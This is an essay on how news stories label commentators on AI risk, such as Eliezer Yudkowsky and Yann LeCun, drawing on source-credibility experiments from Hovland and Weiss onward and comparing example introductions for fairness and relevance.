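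Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* says that reporters often face situations with several right answers, where "the rules we use run out". Introducing Yudkowsky is one of those situations. The published rules require a true and clear description that includes relevant affiliations and avoids stereotypes, but a reporter still has to decide whether he is an expert, which affiliation is relevant and whether his schooling matters.

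The result can frustrate journalists as well as readers. Hugh Linehan (2026) addresses the problem in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a column for The Irish Times. According to its summary line, coverage of the AI debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". An editor may have written that line, but the complaint would also be fair about the 2023 stories that named MIRI without mentioning that Yudkowsky had founded it.

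### Oppenheimer and Pravda

The classic experiment on labels also involved a forecast about a dangerous technology. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. That article ended with the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and with the name of Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, for others. Before the experiment, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

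The researchers asked the students for their opinions five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later. Their main analysis covers the 61 students who were present all three times. Each of them read two articles from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones. The table gives the net change immediately after reading, which is the percentage who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away from it.

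| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | Pravda | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
| Antihistamine drugs | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | Fortune | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
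| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

Overall, the trusted names increased persuasion by 16.4 percentage points. The effect was largest for the submarine, perhaps because history students had no means of judging nuclear engineering. There was no benefit for the future of cinemas, where the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune. A warning about superintelligence is much more like the submarine, because it is hard for readers to judge for themselves.

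Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call this late gain for a distrusted source the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people still remember what an article said after they have stopped connecting it with its source.

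The source's name affected whether the students accepted an article, but they learned about as much from sources they didn't trust. Straight after reading, they answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5% when they didn't.

Hovland and Weiss included no articles without a named source, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made articles more persuasive or Pravda's had made them less so. Those two sources also differ in credibility far more than "decision theorist" and "AI expert" do, so a newspaper's choice of label would probably matter less.

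### Later experiments

*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 studies with 4,502 participants. Each study compared a credible source with one that wasn't, and measured opinions at least twice after participants received the message. The paper reports the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average opinions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' opinions vary.

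Right after the message, *d* was 0.42, and about two weeks later it was 0.23. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical person who heard from the credible source was at first more persuaded than about 66% of those who heard from the other source, and later more persuaded than about 59%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The credible source's advantage shrank by nearly half but, unlike in the Yale experiment, didn't disappear.

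Credibility mattered most to people who had no opinion on the subject and knew little about it. For them the effect was *d* = 0.75 at first and 0.35 later. Many newspaper readers were probably in this position in March 2023, when they first came across the idea that AI might kill everyone, so the hurried labels of that week matter more than those of 2026.

These averages are probably too high for ordinary news stories, because Kumkale and colleagues included only studies in which participants had noticed that one source was more credible. An older review, *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, has a worse version of this problem. It found that a message's source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.63 in two equal groups, but it counted only studies with statistically significant findings. Studies with small effects often miss significance,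 so leaving out nonsignificant results inflates the average.

Where a label appears may also matter. In a separate analysis of the sleeper effect, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that messages from distrusted sources gained more persuasive power over time when people learned about the source afterward and were able and motivated to think about the message. A reader who follows Yudkowsky's argument closely before learning that he is a "doomer" may therefore find it easier to discount the label over time than one who sees it in the headline.

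In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed health posts on X to 180 people from 27 countries, most of them in their twenties. The sender's name appeared with "Dr.", with "MD" or with no title. Either title made the posts more credible, with no significant difference between the two. The title accounted for about 10% of the variation in how far people's ratings changed. Li and colleagues call the effect small, though by the usual conventions it is moderate.

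In the same experiment, neither a link to a scientific source supporting the post nor a profile mentioning a relevant medical background made a significant difference, though a sample of 180 could easily miss a small effect. Still, it is a little alarming that a title had more effect than evidence, and this is a good argument for restricting "Dr." to medicine, as some newsrooms do.

Li and colleagues then simulated a social network and found that, in one type of network, users reached agreement in 763 steps instead of 2,023 when a fifth of the doctors displayed their titles. But the researchers assumed that all the experts held the same opinion and never changed it. Experts on AI risk disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do, and some change their minds.

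News stories often set one source against another. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* tested a similar situation by having people read about a scientist's claim and someone who disagreed with it. In every sample, participants trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the person disagreeing lacked relevant expertise. Vested interests affected belief only among the students in the study. If AI stories work the same way, mentioning that Yudkowsky has no degree would help his opponent as well as hurt him, while mentioning that the opponent owns an AI company would have little effect on most readers.

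Hubner, Coronel and colleagues (2025), in *Do People Value Expertise?*, tracked people's eyes and found that they paid more attention to experts than to non-experts. In a second study, the signs of expertise got lost when people passed the information on to others. Press coverage lost similar detail when other outlets reduced TIME's description of Yudkowsky to "decision theorist".

Readers also judge a source partly by whether they already agree with it. Among the Yale students who read a distrusted source, 51% of those who already agreed with its position thought the conclusion justified, compared with 37% of the rest. Andrews, Walter and Atad (2025), in *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, point out that science has become polarised and expert authority has eroded, so a credible source isn't necessarily persuasive. By late 2026 plenty of readers had firm opinions about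 AI, and a respectful label may no longer persuade many of them.

None of these experiments tested labels for people who warn about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people's views on extinction risk before and after the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. That fits the finding that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. But everyone heard the same speakers with the same introductions, so the survey can't show whether the introductions mattered.

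The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give people the same article quoting a warning from Yudkowsky and change only the words before his name. They would need about 90 readers per label to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.42. An effect of 0.2 is more realistic for a change from "researcher" to "expert", and detecting it would take about 400 readers per label.

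### Eight ways to introduce two people

Reporters have to choose labels before that experiment is done. Suppose a story contrasts Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk with Yann LeCun's. LeCun spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist before starting an AI company. The reporter could introduce the two men in any of these ways.

| Version | Yudkowsky | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | "Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of a nonprofit that campaigns to stop advanced AI, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 95%." | "Yann LeCun, a professor and the founder of an AI company, puts the chance below 0.01%." |
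| Role and schooling | "Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nonprofit founder who left school after eighth grade, puts the chance above 95%." | "Yann LeCun, a company founder who has a doctorate in computer science, puts the chance below 0.01%." |
| "AI expert" | "AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance above 95%." | "AI expert Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%." |
| Loaded word | "AI doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance above 95%." | "AI booster Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%." |

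For each sentence, the reporter can ask whether it is true, whether it bears on the claim that follows, and whether the other side gets the same kind of detail.

The sentences that give only a role are true and evenly matched. They tell readers that each man has built an organisation around his view of AI, which is worth knowing when the two give such different numbers. But they give readers little reason to think either man would know. "Professor" at least suggests that LeCun has studied something, while nothing in Yudkowsky's sentence shows that he has worked on the question for more than two decades. Some readers will think LeCun's company shows that he understands the technology. Others will agree with Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), whose summary line says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable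 commentators, not more". A reporter can mention the company without settling that argument.

Adding each man's schooling keeps both sentences true and parallel in form, and it corrects readers who assumed that Yudkowsky has a doctorate. But schooling has little to do with the claim, because no degree program tests whether someone can forecast extinction, and it takes the place of better information. It would be more relevant if the story quoted the two men on how engineers train a neural network.

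The equality is also a bit artificial, because few reporters would think of mentioning LeCun's doctorate unless they had just mentioned Yudkowsky's eighth-grade education. Steven Pinker is a harder test, because he has impressive credentials in psychology but no degree in computer science. A reporter who tells readers that Yudkowsky has no computer science degree should be willing to write the same about Pinker, or leave it out for both if it seems petty. In a story that set Pinker against Soares, who warns of extinction, only Soares would have a computer science degree.

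"AI expert" is short and treats LeCun and Yudkowsky alike. It is plainly true of LeCun, and defensible for Yudkowsky if readers understand that his subject is alignment rather than the engineering of current models, but the label doesn't make that clear. Its main weakness is that it seems relevant but gives readers no way to choose between two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 9,000. If the word works like "Dr." on a health post, it will make both estimates more believable, even though at least one must be wrong.

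"Doomer" is literally true of Yudkowsky, but it adds nothing to the number at the end of the sentence and can lead readers to dismiss that number before they reach it. "Booster" is the nearest equivalent for LeCun, but it is less accurate because he has long criticised the language models that most AI companies sell. Pairing the two labels therefore doesn't make the story fair. "Pessimist" and "sceptic" would be as short and much less hostile.

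Writers often use a loaded word for only one side. Lehmann's (2026) interview for Quillette is headlined *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, which combines a compliment for the critic's long experience with a term of abuse for his opponents. Yudkowsky has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, so he is also a veteran by length of service. A headline such as "AI veterans disagree about doom" would be fairer because it gives the same kind of detail about both sides, though it would attract fewer readers.

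With a few more words, the reporter could give each man's best claim to be heard and his stake in the outcome:

- "Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s and founded a group that campaigns to stop it, puts the chance of a catastrophe above 95%."
- "Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for his work on neural networks and founded a company that develops AI, puts the chance below 0.01%."

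"Self-taught" covers what readers need to know about Yudkowsky's education without mentioning the eighth grade, and "founded" shows that nobody at the group had to approve him. LeCun still sounds better qualified, which is fair because he is better qualified to explain how neural networks work. Each sentence is about 30 words long, which is too long for a headline but not for a news story.

If there is room for another sentence about each man, it should give his main reason for his number. The Yale students forgot a lot in four weeks, but they remembered as many facts from Pravda and the gossip columnist as from Oppenheimer and Fortune.
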